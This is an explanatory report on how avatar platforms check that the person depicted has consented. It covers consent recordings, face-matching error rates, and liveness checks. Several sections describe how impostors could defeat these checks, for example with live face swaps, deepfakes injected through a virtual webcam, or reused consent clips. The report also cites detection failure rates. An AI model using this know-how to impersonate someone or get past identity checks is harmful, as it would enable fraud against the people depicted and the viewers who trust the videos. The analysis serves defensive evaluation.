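# Consent and identity controls for synthetic human likeness in business video

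## What is a business avatar, and whose permission does it need?

A business avatar is a synthetic video likeness of a person that speaks any script it is given. A user chooses an avatar and types a script into a web platform, which returns a video of a person who appears to say those words to the camera. Suppliers include Synthesia, which started in London in 2017; HeyGen, in Los Angeles; D-ID; and Microsoft, which offers avatars through its Azure cloud service.

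Most of the output is routine corporate video. Training and internal communications were the most common uses among Synthesia's customers, according to Garfinkle (2025) in *AI avatars are here in full force*. The snack company Mondelēz had made 30,000 videos in the first half of that year. The drug maker Merck KGaA used avatars for product updates and multilingual training, and the software company SAP used them in sales and marketing. Low cost is a large part of the appeal, especially for companies that need the same message in many languages. HeyGen's annual recurring revenue (subscription income at the current yearly rate) has passed $200 million, and its users have made more than 118 million videos, according to its chief executive, Xu (2026), in *HeyGen Doubles to $200M ARR in Eight Months*. Synthesia's revenue rose 94% to $113.2 million in 2025, according to filed accounts reported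 in Telecompaper's *Synthesia revenue grows 94% to USD 113.2 million in 2025*.

Suppose the finance chief of a listed company films a short update for staff and investors every quarter. She dislikes filming and usually needs several takes, so her communications team proposes an avatar. She would record once, and from then on the team would type each update and the platform would produce the video.

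### From script to finished video

The software works in stages. In Microsoft's version, a text analyser turns the script into phonemes, the separate sounds of speech. A synthesiser produces the audio, and a renderer predicts the matching lip movements and generates the picture. Synthesia's Express-2 system also animates the rest of the body. One model generates several sets of gestures from the audio, a second scores how well each set fits the speech and keeps the best, and a third turns the chosen movements into photorealistic frames. When Express-2 was introduced, it took about eight minutes to make one minute of video.

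Only a few parts of this process depend on the real person. In Express-2, the gestures come from a general model of how people move when they talk. The result looks like the finance chief because the last model uses reference images to keep her face consistent, and it sounds like her because it uses a voice clone, a synthetic voice that imitates a particular person.

The software needs far less material than it used to. As of July 2025, Microsoft's documentation called for at least 10 minutes of video, preferably from a professional studio, because the service trains a separate model for each person. HeyGen no longer does this. HeyGen Research's *Avatar V* (2026) describes one general model that takes a clip of the person as input each time it makes a video, and copies the face and habits such as talking rhythm and small expressions. Ten seconds of sound are enough for the voice, and Xu puts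 the clip at 15 seconds. In 2023, when a reporter tried the service for Axios' *How to create your own personal deepfake*, HeyGen asked for two minutes of footage and charged $199 to set up an avatar. HeyGen says its newest model, Avatar 6, can work from a single photo.

Needing less footage matters for consent because 15 seconds of video are much easier to get without the person's help than ten minutes of clean studio footage. A finance chief who presents results on a public webcast has already put far more than 15 seconds online. HeyGen's *Avatar V* (2026), a shorter web account, reports that the company's engineers tested the model on 70 cases taken from publicly available videos of people talking. The software can work without the person's agreement, so consent is a requirement set by the platform. HeyGen says in the same account that its production service requires explicit verification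 from the person shown before it makes a custom avatar, and that this person can later ask for the likeness to be removed.

### Types of avatar

Platforms name their products differently and rename them often. The permission an avatar needs depends on whose face appears and what the customer has to provide.

| Type | Whose likeness | What the customer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Stock avatar | A paid actor, or a face that the platform generated | Only a script |
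| Custom avatar from footage | A particular real person | A recording, from seconds to 10 minutes or more |
| Photo avatar | A particular real person | One or more still pictures |
| Invented likeness | Nobody, if the generator works as intended | A written description or a starting design |
| Real-time avatar | Any of the above | The likeness, plus a source of answers |

With a stock avatar, the platform and the actor mostly settle permission between themselves, and the customer is bound by the resulting terms. For example, Synthesia bars customers from using its filmed stock avatars in promotional content.

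For custom avatars of real people, Synthesia accepts a photo, a webcam recording, existing footage or a studio shoot. It recommends the photo to most users and the studio version, which costs $1,000 if the customer films the footage, for leadership messages. The finance chief's team would probably choose the studio version. HeyGen asks photo users for recent, clear pictures from several angles (*How to create an Avatar using photos*). The distinction between footage and photos is becoming less useful, though, because HeyGen says its Avatar V can learn how a person moves from a short video and apply that motion to any photo of them. The finance chief could record at home and appear in a boardroom, wearing a suit from an old photo.

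An avatar of a supposedly invented person can still raise consent problems, because a text prompt can ask for somebody real and image generators reproduce faces well. Synthesia's *Synthetic Avatars* describes a process in which a customer sends a brief covering look, clothes and tone, then approves an image and a short demonstration video. A quicker option, the company's Avatar Builder, works from a starter concept or a text prompt, according to Synthesia. Its help pages have advertised AI-generated presenters as having "no consent risks", which is too strong a claim. In *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*, Voica (2026), writing as the company's head of policy, said that these avatars rely on image models from other firms, and that Synthesia therefore depends increasingly on those firms' checks to catch attempts to copy a real person.

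Real-time avatars answer a viewer instead of reading a finished script. To make a custom one, the supplier LiveAvatar asks for two minutes of footage and a consent recording, according to its *Custom Avatar Questions*. HeyGen says its streaming system shows the first frame in under five seconds and then generates video faster than it plays. Synthesia opened a similar service to large customers in July 2026. Synthesia's *Interactive Avatar API* lets customers connect their own voice system and a language model that chooses the words, while Synthesia controls the avatar's face and generates the video.

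### The people involved

When Garfinkle made an avatar for her article, she read the lines at her own laptop and got the result a day later. She was both the person shown and the person who made the avatar, but inside a company these are usually different people.

In the running example, the finance chief is the depicted person, whose face and voice the avatar reproduces. The customer is her employer, which holds the account and pays for it. A communications manager operates the account and writes the scripts. The finance chief may never log in, since Synthesia lets an account holder send an avatar request to someone who has no account (*Add Avatars & Voice Personalization*). The platform runs the software and sets the rules. The viewers include employees, analysts and perhaps a supplier waiting for payment.

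The platform keeps more control than a film crew would. Farley explains in *What is a custom avatar?* that a customer cannot download an avatar and run it elsewhere, and that it leaves Synthesia only as part of a finished video. So every new sentence from the finance chief's avatar has to pass through the platform. But the finished video is an ordinary file, and anyone who receives it can copy it, cut it or post it out of context.

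Viewers have the least information for judging whether a video is real. HeyGen advertises Avatar 6 as "84.4% indistinguishable" from real footage. That figure comes from a test in which raters saw a real clip and an avatar clip side by side, with the same sentence and audio, and picked the avatar as the real one 42.2% of the time. HeyGen doubled that number so that pure guessing would score 100%. In a separate test with single clips, raters judged genuine recordings to be real 78.9% of the time, avatars with the person's own voice 65.1%, and avatars with HeyGen's synthetic voice 56.5%. These are the company's own tests, and people who know the finance chief well might do better. Still, an employee who glances at a two-minute update is unlikely to be able to tell by eye whether it is real.

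A business avatar first needs the permission of the person it depicts. The finance chief's updates also commit her employer, so the company has to authorise what she appears to say about its results, as it would for a speech. Even if she has agreed to the avatar, the communications manager needs both her approval and the company's for the script.

### Four questions inside "consent"

When the finance chief stood in front of a camera, a single event settled nearly everything. Her colleagues could see that it was her, she knew what the recording was for, and she spoke the words. An avatar splits that event into parts that can happen months apart, or not happen. "She gave her consent" can then mean a yes to any of four questions:

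1. Is the person in the consent recording the person in the footage?
2. Who is that person?
3. What did they agree to?
4. Did they approve this particular video?

A consent recording is a clip in which the depicted person reads a statement agreeing to the avatar. Comparing it with the footage used to make the avatar can show that the same face appears in both, but not whose face it is. A man who records both clips himself will pass this check, and he can then caption his avatar "Chief Financial Officer" and send it to a supplier who has never met the real one. To establish who someone is, the platform or the company needs evidence from outside the recordings, such as an identity document or a colleague who knows the person. Even when a company is sure who its chief financial officer is, an employee can upload footage of somebody else.

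The scope of the agreement depends on its wording. Microsoft requires the person to agree to the use of their image and voice data to train an avatar model and a synthetic version of their voice. That covers creating the avatar, but leaves open whether the finance chief has also accepted its use in a redundancy announcement, a sales pitch in Portuguese, or videos that appear after she has left for a competitor. This uncertainty grows as platforms find more uses for one recording. In its May 2026 release notes, HeyGen (2026) promoted a single identity for recorded video, live conversation and other companies' software, and suggested that an avatar used in a keynote one day could answer customer questions the next morning. A person who agreed to the keynote may not have expected the second use. The Axios reporter raised this problem in 2023, when she asked who would own the rights to her avatar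 and said she did not want employers to be able to make staff say whatever the company liked.

Approval of a particular video is the easiest of the four to forget, because the avatar works without it. Suppose a communications manager types last quarter's margin into an executive's script for this quarter. The executive's identity is not in doubt and she agreed to quarterly updates, but thousands of people now watch her avatar give a wrong figure that she never read. Requiring her sign-off before publication would deal with this. Real-time avatars can't have this sign-off, because nobody knows what they will say until a viewer asks something. The depicted person can approve the documents behind the answers and the topics to avoid, but not the sentences. Some executives already accept this. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) reports that Jeremy Allaire,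 chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an AI agent on his interviews, public writing and internal messages, and let it talk to his more than 1,000 employees.

### Two threats

One danger is misuse of an avatar on a platform. An outsider might open an account and try to make an avatar of the finance chief from her webcast. A resentful employee, or a criminal with a stolen password, might use a genuine avatar to announce something false. In all these cases the platform has some ability to intervene, because it holds the account and processes the script before any video exists.

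The other danger is a deepfake made with other tools. A deepfake is synthetic or altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. It may be technically no different from an approved avatar video, except that the person has not given permission. Axios even called its own reporter's approved avatar a "personal deepfake". Tools for making deepfakes are not hard to find. HeyGen itself has published a research model that builds talking avatars from short video clips, along with the code to run it, and HeyGen's *Generate Your Talking Avatar from Video Reference* lists the four companion models that a user must add. Setup takes some skill, but a person who runs the model on their own computer needs no account and does not have to pass a consent check. Axios predicted this in 2023, saying that whatever AI could do with safeguards would soon be available without them.

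A company can reduce the risk of colleagues misusing the finance chief's avatar, but it has much less influence over outsiders who fake her likeness. Comms With AI, an advisory site, tested Synthesia, HeyGen and Google Vids and cloned its own founder. Its *AI avatar video for comms teams* then told communications teams to keep avatar video "off your name". If the finance chief followed that advice, she would have no avatar for colleagues to misuse. But a fraudster could still use her online webcasts to fake her face on a video call, as criminals have done when posing as executives to obtain payments.

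## How do platforms check that the person shown agreed?

Most avatar platforms ask the depicted person to record a short statement of consent, and software then compares that recording with the photo or footage used to make the avatar. Synthesia, HeyGen, D-ID and Microsoft all do this for at least some avatars of real people. The actors behind stock avatars have to consent too, according to Synthesia's *AI Governance Practices*.

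Some platforms ask for much less. Vyond, a video platform, asks customers to tick a box confirming that they have the right to use a picture (*Tips for Photo to Avatar*). That promise may be useful in a later dispute, but the person shown takes no part in it and may never hear about it. A consent recording is better evidence because the person shown has to take part.

### Making the recording

Once the communications manager has footage of the finance chief, the finance chief can give her consent remotely. On Synthesia, an enterprise customer can enter her name and email address, and the platform sends her a link that expires after seven days, according to Synthesia's *Create an Avatar*. HeyGen lets her scan a QR code and record her consent on her own phone, as HeyGen's *Recording your Consent Video* explains, though the team has to submit the recording together with the avatar footage.

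The finance chief then reads a statement aloud. HeyGen wants its text read exactly as written, in under 30 seconds. The video service Pictory, which passes its own customers' consent clips to HeyGen, gives the wording in *What is the consent footage needed to create an avatar clone*. The speaker states their name and allows HeyGen to use the footage "to build a HeyGen Avatar" for its platform. The statement doesn't mention an employer, limit the topics or set an end date, so the clip would do little to resolve a later dispute between the finance chief and her company over what it could do with her avatar.

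Microsoft's *How to create a custom text to speech avatar* gives a script that is a little more specific, because the speaker also names the customer's company. Synthesia's *Photo Avatars Content Moderation* requires speakers to make clear that they understand their likeness will become a digital avatar and that this avatar can generate videos. Platforms keep the required words short and general, and a valid statement shows that somebody said them.

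D-ID also displays a new passcode on the screen each time, which the speaker has to read aloud. Synthesia asks for a spoken passcode for photo avatars, and HeyGen includes a code in some of its consent texts. A fraudster can't cut a consent statement out of old recordings, such as the finance chief's public webcasts, because they don't contain the new code. The passcode shows that somebody produced the clip after the platform issued the code, but a synthetic face can read out a new code too, so platforms need a liveness check to establish that the speaker is real.

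The code's value depends on how often the person has to read a new one. D-ID saves a valid consent recording to the account, and the customer can reuse it for later avatars. This is convenient for an executive who wants a second avatar in different clothes. But if the account holder makes it a year later, the old recording doesn't show that the executive still agrees or even knows about it.

Some platforms require consent to be recorded live, which gives the customer no opportunity to edit the clip between filming and submission, at least if the video really comes from a camera. D-ID accepts consent only from a webcam and says it bans uploads for security reasons. Synthesia requires a live consent recording even when the customer uploads older footage for the avatar.

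HeyGen makes an exception for enterprise customers, who may upload the consent statement as a file, and Microsoft's process for video avatars uses an uploaded file for everyone. Uploading suits a studio shoot, where a crew can film the statement and the avatar footage on the same day. But the platform has less evidence of when and how the customer made the file. For example, a company could film a statement in January for a training project and upload it in June for a different project.

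### Checking the recording

Software can then check the words in the recording. D-ID transcribes the speech and compares the text with the script, including the passcode. Microsoft also verifies that the statement matches its script. This catches skipped sentences and clips of the person talking about something else. It doesn't establish whether the speaker agreed willingly, because an employee under pressure from a manager reads the same words as a volunteer. The check may also fail more often for people with strong accents or speech impairments, since D-ID warns that mispronounced words can make a consent fail.

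Face matching checks that the person reading the consent statement is the person shown in the avatar. Without it, the communications manager could read the finance chief's statement herself. HeyGen measures the face in the avatar footage and in the consent recording, then compares the two sets of measurements (*Biometric Information Privacy Notice*, 2024, last updated May 2026). Microsoft compares the face in the statement with randomly chosen videos from the training footage. Random selection is sensible because a customer could otherwise put one matching clip first and fill the rest of the set with somebody else.

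A face match does not show that the voice belongs to the same person. In Synthesia's photo route, the customer supplies a picture and can add a separate voice sample, so the face and the voice may come from different people. A man could submit his own photo, record his own consent statement and attach a sample of his finance chief's voice, and the face match would pass. Only comparing the sample with the voice in the consent recording would reveal the problem. D-ID uses a third-party tool to compare the voices, and Synthesia's *Privacy Policy* lists voice among the features that the company compares. HeyGen mentions only the face when describing its consent match. In its rules for custom voices, Microsoft reserves the right to compare the statement with the training audio but does not promise to do so every time.

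Some checks require human judgement. Synthesia's moderators can reject a photo avatar if the speaker seems confused or coerced, if someone else in the recording makes it unclear who is consenting, or if the video shows a screen being played back. They also treat attempts to make avatars of celebrities, public figures and executives as a warning sign. The finance chief's role could therefore trigger extra scrutiny when she uses Synthesia's request link, even though Synthesia advertises the link as a way to get avatars of a company's executives. The scrutiny is reasonable because a fake executive is useful to criminals. But Synthesia doesn't explain what evidence would satisfy a moderator, so a genuine executive may have trouble convincing one.

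Human reviewers can notice signs that a face comparison doesn't check for, such as a glance at someone off camera before each sentence. But they see less than a minute of video of a stranger, and someone who agreed under pressure or misunderstood the company's plans may look comfortable.

### The procedures compared

Platforms revise these procedures often, and the dates below show how recent each description is.

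| Platform and avatar | As of | How the person records consent | What the platform compares | Exceptions and extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesia, from photo or video | November 2026; photo rules June 2026; privacy policy March 2026 | Live only, with a spoken passcode for photo avatars; enterprise customers can send a link | Face and voice | Moderators review photo avatars; studio avatars get a manual check |
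| HeyGen, from video | June 2026; biometric notice May 2026 | Live by webcam or phone, with fixed wording and sometimes a code | Face | Enterprise customers may upload a file; people can request human review |
| D-ID, V3 Instant Avatar | April 2026 | Webcam only, with a changing passcode | Words, face and voice | The customer can reuse a valid consent |
| Microsoft, from video | July 2025 | Uploaded file that names the person and company | Words and face | Only approved customers have access |
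| Microsoft, from photo | February 2026; self-service since June 2026 | Consent video if the photo shows a real person | No method described | An invented face needs no consent video |
| Vyond, from photo | June 2026 | None; the customer ticks a box | No method described | None described |

D-ID has the strictest recording rules, because it combines a webcam, a passcode and checks of both face and voice, but its reuse option weakens them for every avatar after the first. Synthesia's current process is almost as strict and adds human review. People who don't want software to analyse their face can choose a studio avatar, for which Synthesia does the check by hand. HeyGen's live recording rule applies to video-based avatars, and its consent instructions don't set out a procedure for avatars made from photos. This is a notable gap now that HeyGen's newest model can work from a single picture.

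In February 2026, Microsoft offered custom photo avatars only through a manual process, and customers had to supply a consent video if the photo showed a real person. In June, Microsoft's *Generally Available* (2026) announced that customers could make these avatars themselves in an online portal, in hours instead of weeks. The announcement doesn't mention consent. The manual process gave Microsoft's staff a chance to check whether a supposedly invented person was real. With self-service, protection depends largely on whether the portal requests consent by default or lets customers simply declare that the face is invented. Synthesia avoids this question in its photo route by refusing AI-generated images, and it handles invented avatars through separate tools.

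### How software decides that two faces match

Face matching software scores how similar two faces are, and someone has to choose the threshold for a match. Grother (2026) describes the process in *Face Recognition*, a talk for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of face recognition software. The software finds and straightens the face in each image. A neural network then turns each face into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of two people. The software compares the templates to produce a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches the threshold.

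Two kinds of error follow from this:

- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold.
- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below it.

For the finance chief, a false match would mean that the platform accepted a stranger's consent recording as hers, and a false non-match that it rejected her own. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer but false non-matches more common. The system's owner chooses the threshold, so it reflects which error the owner considers worse. Synthesia, HeyGen, D-ID and Microsoft give no thresholds or error rates in the documents that describe their consent checks. Synthesia says it may use Amazon Web Services for verification, but the same software can produce different error rates at different thresholds.

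NIST tests face recognition software by fixing the false match rate and measuring how often the software fails to match two images of the same person. The figures below come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a summary of NIST's results as of October 19, 2026, by the face recognition company Neurotechnology. NIST's summary table listed one algorithm from each of 451 developers.

| Images compared | False match rate | False non-match rate, best | False non-match rate, median |
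|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa photo and border photo, heads turned at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and photo from an unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

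Ageing is a small problem for adults. Even the median algorithm fails less than 1% of the time on good pictures taken 12 years apart, so the finance chief could probably use an old photo. The conditions in which she records her consent matter more. At the kiosks, where nobody adjusts the camera, many people look down or stand partly out of the frame, and the best algorithm fails 17 times as often as it does with mugshots. A consent clip recorded on a phone in a dim hotel room may have some of the same faults. HeyGen tells users that it won't accept clips that are too dark or blurry, which is a sensible way to avoid errors before the comparison starts.

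The choice of software also makes a large difference. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in NIST's March 2026 update, an algorithm ranked 112th had a false non-match rate of 1.08% for border photos. The best algorithm in the October results had a rate of 0.28% on the same kind of test.

None of these tests compares a webcam recording with a photo or video that the customer has chosen, as avatar platforms must. ROC (2024), a face recognition company, made a similar complaint about identity checks in a talk at a NIST conference, saying that nobody knew which supplier was most accurate at matching a selfie with a driving licence or passport. The NIST figures suggest that a careful platform can get a low error rate with good images, but they don't measure the rate that any avatar platform actually gets.

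Error rates also vary between groups of people. In one of Grother's examples, NIST ran one algorithm at one threshold, which should have given about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. For two men aged 20 to 35 from the same region, the rates he highlights range from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550. For many pairs from different regions, the rate was about 1 in a million. An impostor who shares the target's age, sex and origin therefore has a better chance than the 1 in 33,000 rate suggests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that face recognition systems make more errors with Black people, women, East Asians and older people, although they can be highly accurate when the person cooperates and conditions are good.

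Identical twins are a more obvious difficulty, because the software often can't tell them apart. Grother puts them at about 0.7% of the US population. This will rarely matter in business video, since the impersonator would have to be the person's twin.

### What 10,000 applications would look like

Even a small error rate affects a lot of people when a platform has many users. For identity services that check people online, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cap the false match rate at 1 in 10,000 and the false non-match rate at 1 in 100. These guidelines don't apply to avatar platforms, but their limits are useful as an example.

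If 10,000 honest people each submit footage and a genuine consent recording, software with a false non-match rate of 1% wrongly rejects 100 of them. It would reject 334 at the rate of the best algorithm in the kiosk test, and 1,317 at the median rate.

The same batch might also include 20 impostors, who upload footage of other people and read the consent statement themselves. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching, the expected number who get through is 0.002, or about one impostor in every 500 batches of this size. The software rejects practically all of the impostors, but 100 of the roughly 120 people it rejects are honest.

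Rejected applications are difficult to review because they include five honest applicants for every impostor. Many of the honest applicants are annoyed, and some are senior executives. Reviewers could easily start to assume that a rejection is a technical fault. If they then approve half of the impostors by mistake, ten impostors get an avatar, even though the software worked almost perfectly.

Letting people try again helps with some errors. If failures were random, only about one of the 100 honest people would fail twice. In practice they aren't, because a person whose photo is too blurry will probably fail again until they change it. Each retry also gives an impostor another chance, so a platform should limit attempts or at least review accounts that make many.

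Adding more checks also increases wrongful rejections. If a platform compares voices as well as faces, and the voice check wrongly rejects 1% of honest people independently of the face check, the number of wrongful rejections rises from 100 to 199. The voice check may still be worth adding, because it catches cases that the face check can't, but a platform with several checks needs enough staff to help people who are wrongly rejected.

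The calculation for impostors is also optimistic, because a false match rate measures how often the software mistakes one person for another when nobody is trying to fool it. Someone who recruits a lookalike, or puts a synthetic version of the finance chief's face in front of the camera, has a much better chance of passing than 1 in 10,000.

Human reviewers may not be much help in close cases. Grother says software is now far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or short of time. A moderator who sees hundreds of strangers a day fits that description fairly well. NIST's guidelines require identity services to train staff who compare faces, to test them every year and to include practice with relatives, twins and lookalikes. Synthesia says its moderators check that the photo and the video show the same person, but it doesn't describe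 how it trains them.

People have an advantage with faces they know well, according to Grother. An assistant who has worked with the finance chief for six years might spot a problem that both the software and the moderator miss. A company that orders avatars of its executives could therefore ask somebody who knows each executive to watch the consent recording before the platform makes the avatar.

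### Why a match doesn't prove a name or a job title

Platforms tend to call these checks identity verification. Synthesia, for instance, describes "verifying your identity" by comparing data from the avatar material with data from the consent recording. Such checks identify the person only in the sense that one recording confirms the other. The software doesn't look up the face in a register or return a name.

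A man who records both clips himself can therefore pass as an invented finance director called Daniel Marsh. Microsoft's extra fields wouldn't necessarily prevent this. The customer has to type the speaker's name and the company's name, and the company's name has to match the one in the recording. This prevents mix-ups and makes it harder to reuse a statement made for another company. But the customer's side supplies both the typed name and the spoken name, so a match between them doesn't show that the name is the one on the man's passport.

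Grother describes the usual way to establish a legal name, which is to scan an identity document, take the portrait from it, capture a live image of the person and compare the two faces. A match here links the person to a legal name, because one of the pictures comes from a government-issued document with a name on it. The result is only as reliable as the document check. NIST's guidelines allow automated systems to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents, 1,000 times the false match rate they allow for faces.

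HeyGen says that it may share biometric information with identity verification services for security and fraud prevention. But it doesn't ask for an identity document in its instructions for consent recordings, and neither do Synthesia, D-ID or Microsoft in their published procedures. There are decent reasons not to ask. Most customers want a training video, and the legal name hardly matters when an avatar of a warehouse manager explains forklift safety to colleagues. Many employees would also object to sending a passport to a video company, and the company would have to protect a large collection of identity documents.

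Checking identity matters more when viewers have never met the person, and the job title may then matter even more than the name. A passport doesn't list an employer, so someone could pass a document check under their real name without being the finance director they claim to be. Only the company can confirm the person's role, through its staff directory, a public filing or a colleague who knows them.

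Sending an avatar request to the finance chief's company email address adds little evidence about who she is. In Synthesia's process, the requester chooses the address and also gets a copy of the link to send on as a reminder, so a completed recording doesn't prove that the owner of the mailbox opened the message. The face match still protects the finance chief if the customer uses her real photo. A company that wants to rely on the email should make the request from an account it controls, send it to an address from its own directory, and then confirm with her directly.

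### Checking the customer

A platform can ask who wants to make the avatar and why, as well as examining the recording. Microsoft does the most to check this. It lists custom avatars among its Limited Access services, so customers must fill in a registration form and wait for approval. It offers these services only for certain uses and only to customers who work directly with a Microsoft account team, which excludes most people who sign up with a credit card.

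Microsoft's rules for custom voices require the customer to select one or more uses on a form, and the customer may use the voice only for those that Microsoft approves. Microsoft can ask the customer to confirm the information again later. The customer must also guarantee that it has the speaker's explicit written permission, and must give the speaker a document explaining the technology beforehand. The written permission can cover matters that a 30-second statement leaves out, such as the purpose of the videos.

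In *Custom Avatar*, a May post on Microsoft's support forum, Amrutha M (2026) asked why an application to use custom avatars had received no answer. A moderator replied that approval typically takes one to two weeks and sometimes longer, and a second moderator confirmed that only managed customers could use the feature. In its general guidance, Microsoft promises a reply within 5 to 10 business days but also warns of delays. The wait will probably turn away criminals who need a convincing video quickly, along with some small businesses that have legitimate uses for one.

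This vetting helps explain why Microsoft can accept an uploaded consent file while D-ID requires a webcam recording. Microsoft knows which company is responsible and has a contract with it, so the company risks losing access if the consent statement is false. D-ID relies much more on the recording. Neither method fully replaces the other, because a strict recording procedure doesn't establish that the customer is a real business, and a vetted business can still submit a recording that its employee never meant for this purpose.

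Other platforms limit some features to certain plans. Synthesia offers photo avatars only to paying customers and request links only to enterprise accounts, while HeyGen lets enterprise customers upload consent files. An enterprise contract usually involves a named company and a sales conversation, which makes anonymous misuse harder. But neither Synthesia's instructions for making an avatar nor HeyGen's instructions for recording consent describe a check that the company appears in a business register, or that the account user has authority to order an avatar of the company's finance chief. Under HeyGen's arrangement with Pictory, the person who wants the avatar is Pictory's customer, and HeyGen receives a consent clip from somebody it may know nothing else about.

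Vetting is also least useful against people inside an approved company. Suppose a manager at one of Microsoft's approved customers has a consent video that a colleague recorded for a safety course. The manager uploads it again with the old footage and builds a second avatar for a sales campaign. Nobody asks the colleague, who is the only person who could object. The script is correct, the company name and face match, and Microsoft has approved the company for both training and sales videos.

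## How well do these checks stop someone making an avatar of another person?

A consent check works well against an impostor who shows his own face, because face matching will almost certainly reject him. It is much weaker against an impostor who submits a deepfake of the finance chief as the consent recording, because a good fake looks enough like the finance chief to pass face matching. A voice clone can pass a voice comparison for the same reason.

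On their own, a matching face and a correct passcode show only that somebody sent a convincing video. The platform therefore also needs a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of a real camera.

### Two ways to submit a fake

In a presentation attack, the impostor shows a real camera something fake, such as a photo, a mask or a screen playing a video. In an injection attack, the impostor replaces the camera's picture before the software analyses it. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a technical specification from the European standards body CEN, gives the example of a deepfake sent through a virtual webcam, a program that the computer treats as a camera.

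If someone puts a screen in front of the camera, a moderator may notice glare or a visible edge. An injected video never passes through a lens, so the software has to look for flaws in the fake itself or for signs that the picture didn't come from a physical camera. A specialist quoted by Biometric Update says a robust system needs both kinds of defence.

D-ID and Synthesia require a live consent recording and refuse uploaded files, but a virtual camera can inject a synthetic video as though it were live. The rule is therefore only a small obstacle unless the platform also looks for injection.

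The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test defences against presentation attacks. It uses two error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine attempts that the system rejects as attacks.

CEN explains that the ISO/IEC 30107 series covers only fakes physically presented to the camera. A liveness check could pass a test under these standards and still be easy to fool by injection, which feeds fake images or video into the system without going through the camera.

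CEN wrote a specification, CEN/TS 18099, to fill this gap. It sets out how laboratories should test a system with different fakes and injection methods, and how they should rate each attack by the time, expertise and equipment it takes. CEN approved it in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years. The international counterpart, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is a working draft. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that its publication is planned for 2027, and that the test laboratory iBeta has started offering tests against the European specification.

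If a platform tells the finance chief's company that its liveness check is certified, the company should ask which of these attacks the laboratory tried. HeyGen's instructions for recording consent mention neither standard.

### How well liveness checks perform

The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 liveness systems against presentation attacks, and most fell short of its targets. Three of the six active systems, which ask the person to do something, caught enough attacks to meet the department's minimum. Only one of the 12 passive systems, which just analyse the picture, did so, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

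That passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine attempts. An active system from Idemia Public Security accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine attempts and took 23 seconds. Another active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine attempts. The choice of supplier therefore matters a lot, even without injection attacks.

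In *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), Firc, Drtil and colleagues tested a prototype against injected fakes. Six volunteers each recorded six sessions as themselves and 12 with a live face swap, which put another person's face over their own. The fakes came from two publicly available programs and imitated 24 people. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed actions in random order, such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye. The complete system accepted 2 of the 72 fakes and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions.

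The researchers also measured which actions made the fakes easier to detect, using an existing detector not trained on these two programs. The table shows the chance that the detector gave a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine clip. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the person did | Fakes from one program | Fakes from the other program |
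|---|---|---|
| Held still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined two demands | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Across whole sessions, the value rose from 0.878 when people held still to 0.988 when they performed the actions. This is fairly strong evidence for asking people to move, but weaker evidence for any particular movement, because with only six volunteers, most of the differences between actions could be due to chance. The clearest result is that covering the face made one program's fakes harder to detect, possibly because that program had a feature for handling objects in front of the face. An action that exposes fakes now may stop working as the programs improve.

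This is a concern for platforms that rely on a spoken passcode. Reading a code aloud mostly moves the mouth, and the most similar actions in the experiment, changes of expression, brought no clear improvement. Firc and colleagues didn't test speech, so their result is only suggestive for passcodes, but a platform could easily ask people to turn their heads as well.

People also took longer to complete an action when using the two face-swap programs, typically 4.0 and 3.6 seconds, compared with 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions. A platform could treat a slow response as a warning sign, but it would have to set the limit for its own system, since a poor connection might also cause delay.

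In the earlier calculation, each batch had 10,000 honest applicants and 20 impostors showing their own faces, and about one impostor got past face matching in every 500 batches. If all 20 instead used live face swaps that matched the target, and the liveness check performed as it did in this experiment, about one would get through in every two batches. The liveness check would also reject about 1,100 of the honest applicants in each batch. The estimate for face swaps is very uncertain because it is based on two accepted fakes, but it shows how much of the protection depends on the liveness check.

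Commercial systems may do much better than this prototype. The supplier iProov reports in *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* that its product blocked every injection attempt during 40 days of independent testing, with a false rejection rate of 1.3%. At that rate, the check would reject 130 of the 10,000 honest applicants. The summary is iProov's own, but it refers to an outside laboratory and a published specification.

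It is harder to say how many criminals could carry out such an attack. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 face-swapping tools that people had discussed or advertised online between July 2024 and April 2025. Five could swap faces in real time, and three of those could feed the result into a live check. The report relied on the tools' own documentation and websites for these claims and did not test them. It also reviewed eight injection tools and judged that most would struggle to beat modern identity checks reliably. That is mildly reassuring, but the tools are more than a year and a half old, and fakes have improved since then.

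### Attempts to pass real consent checks

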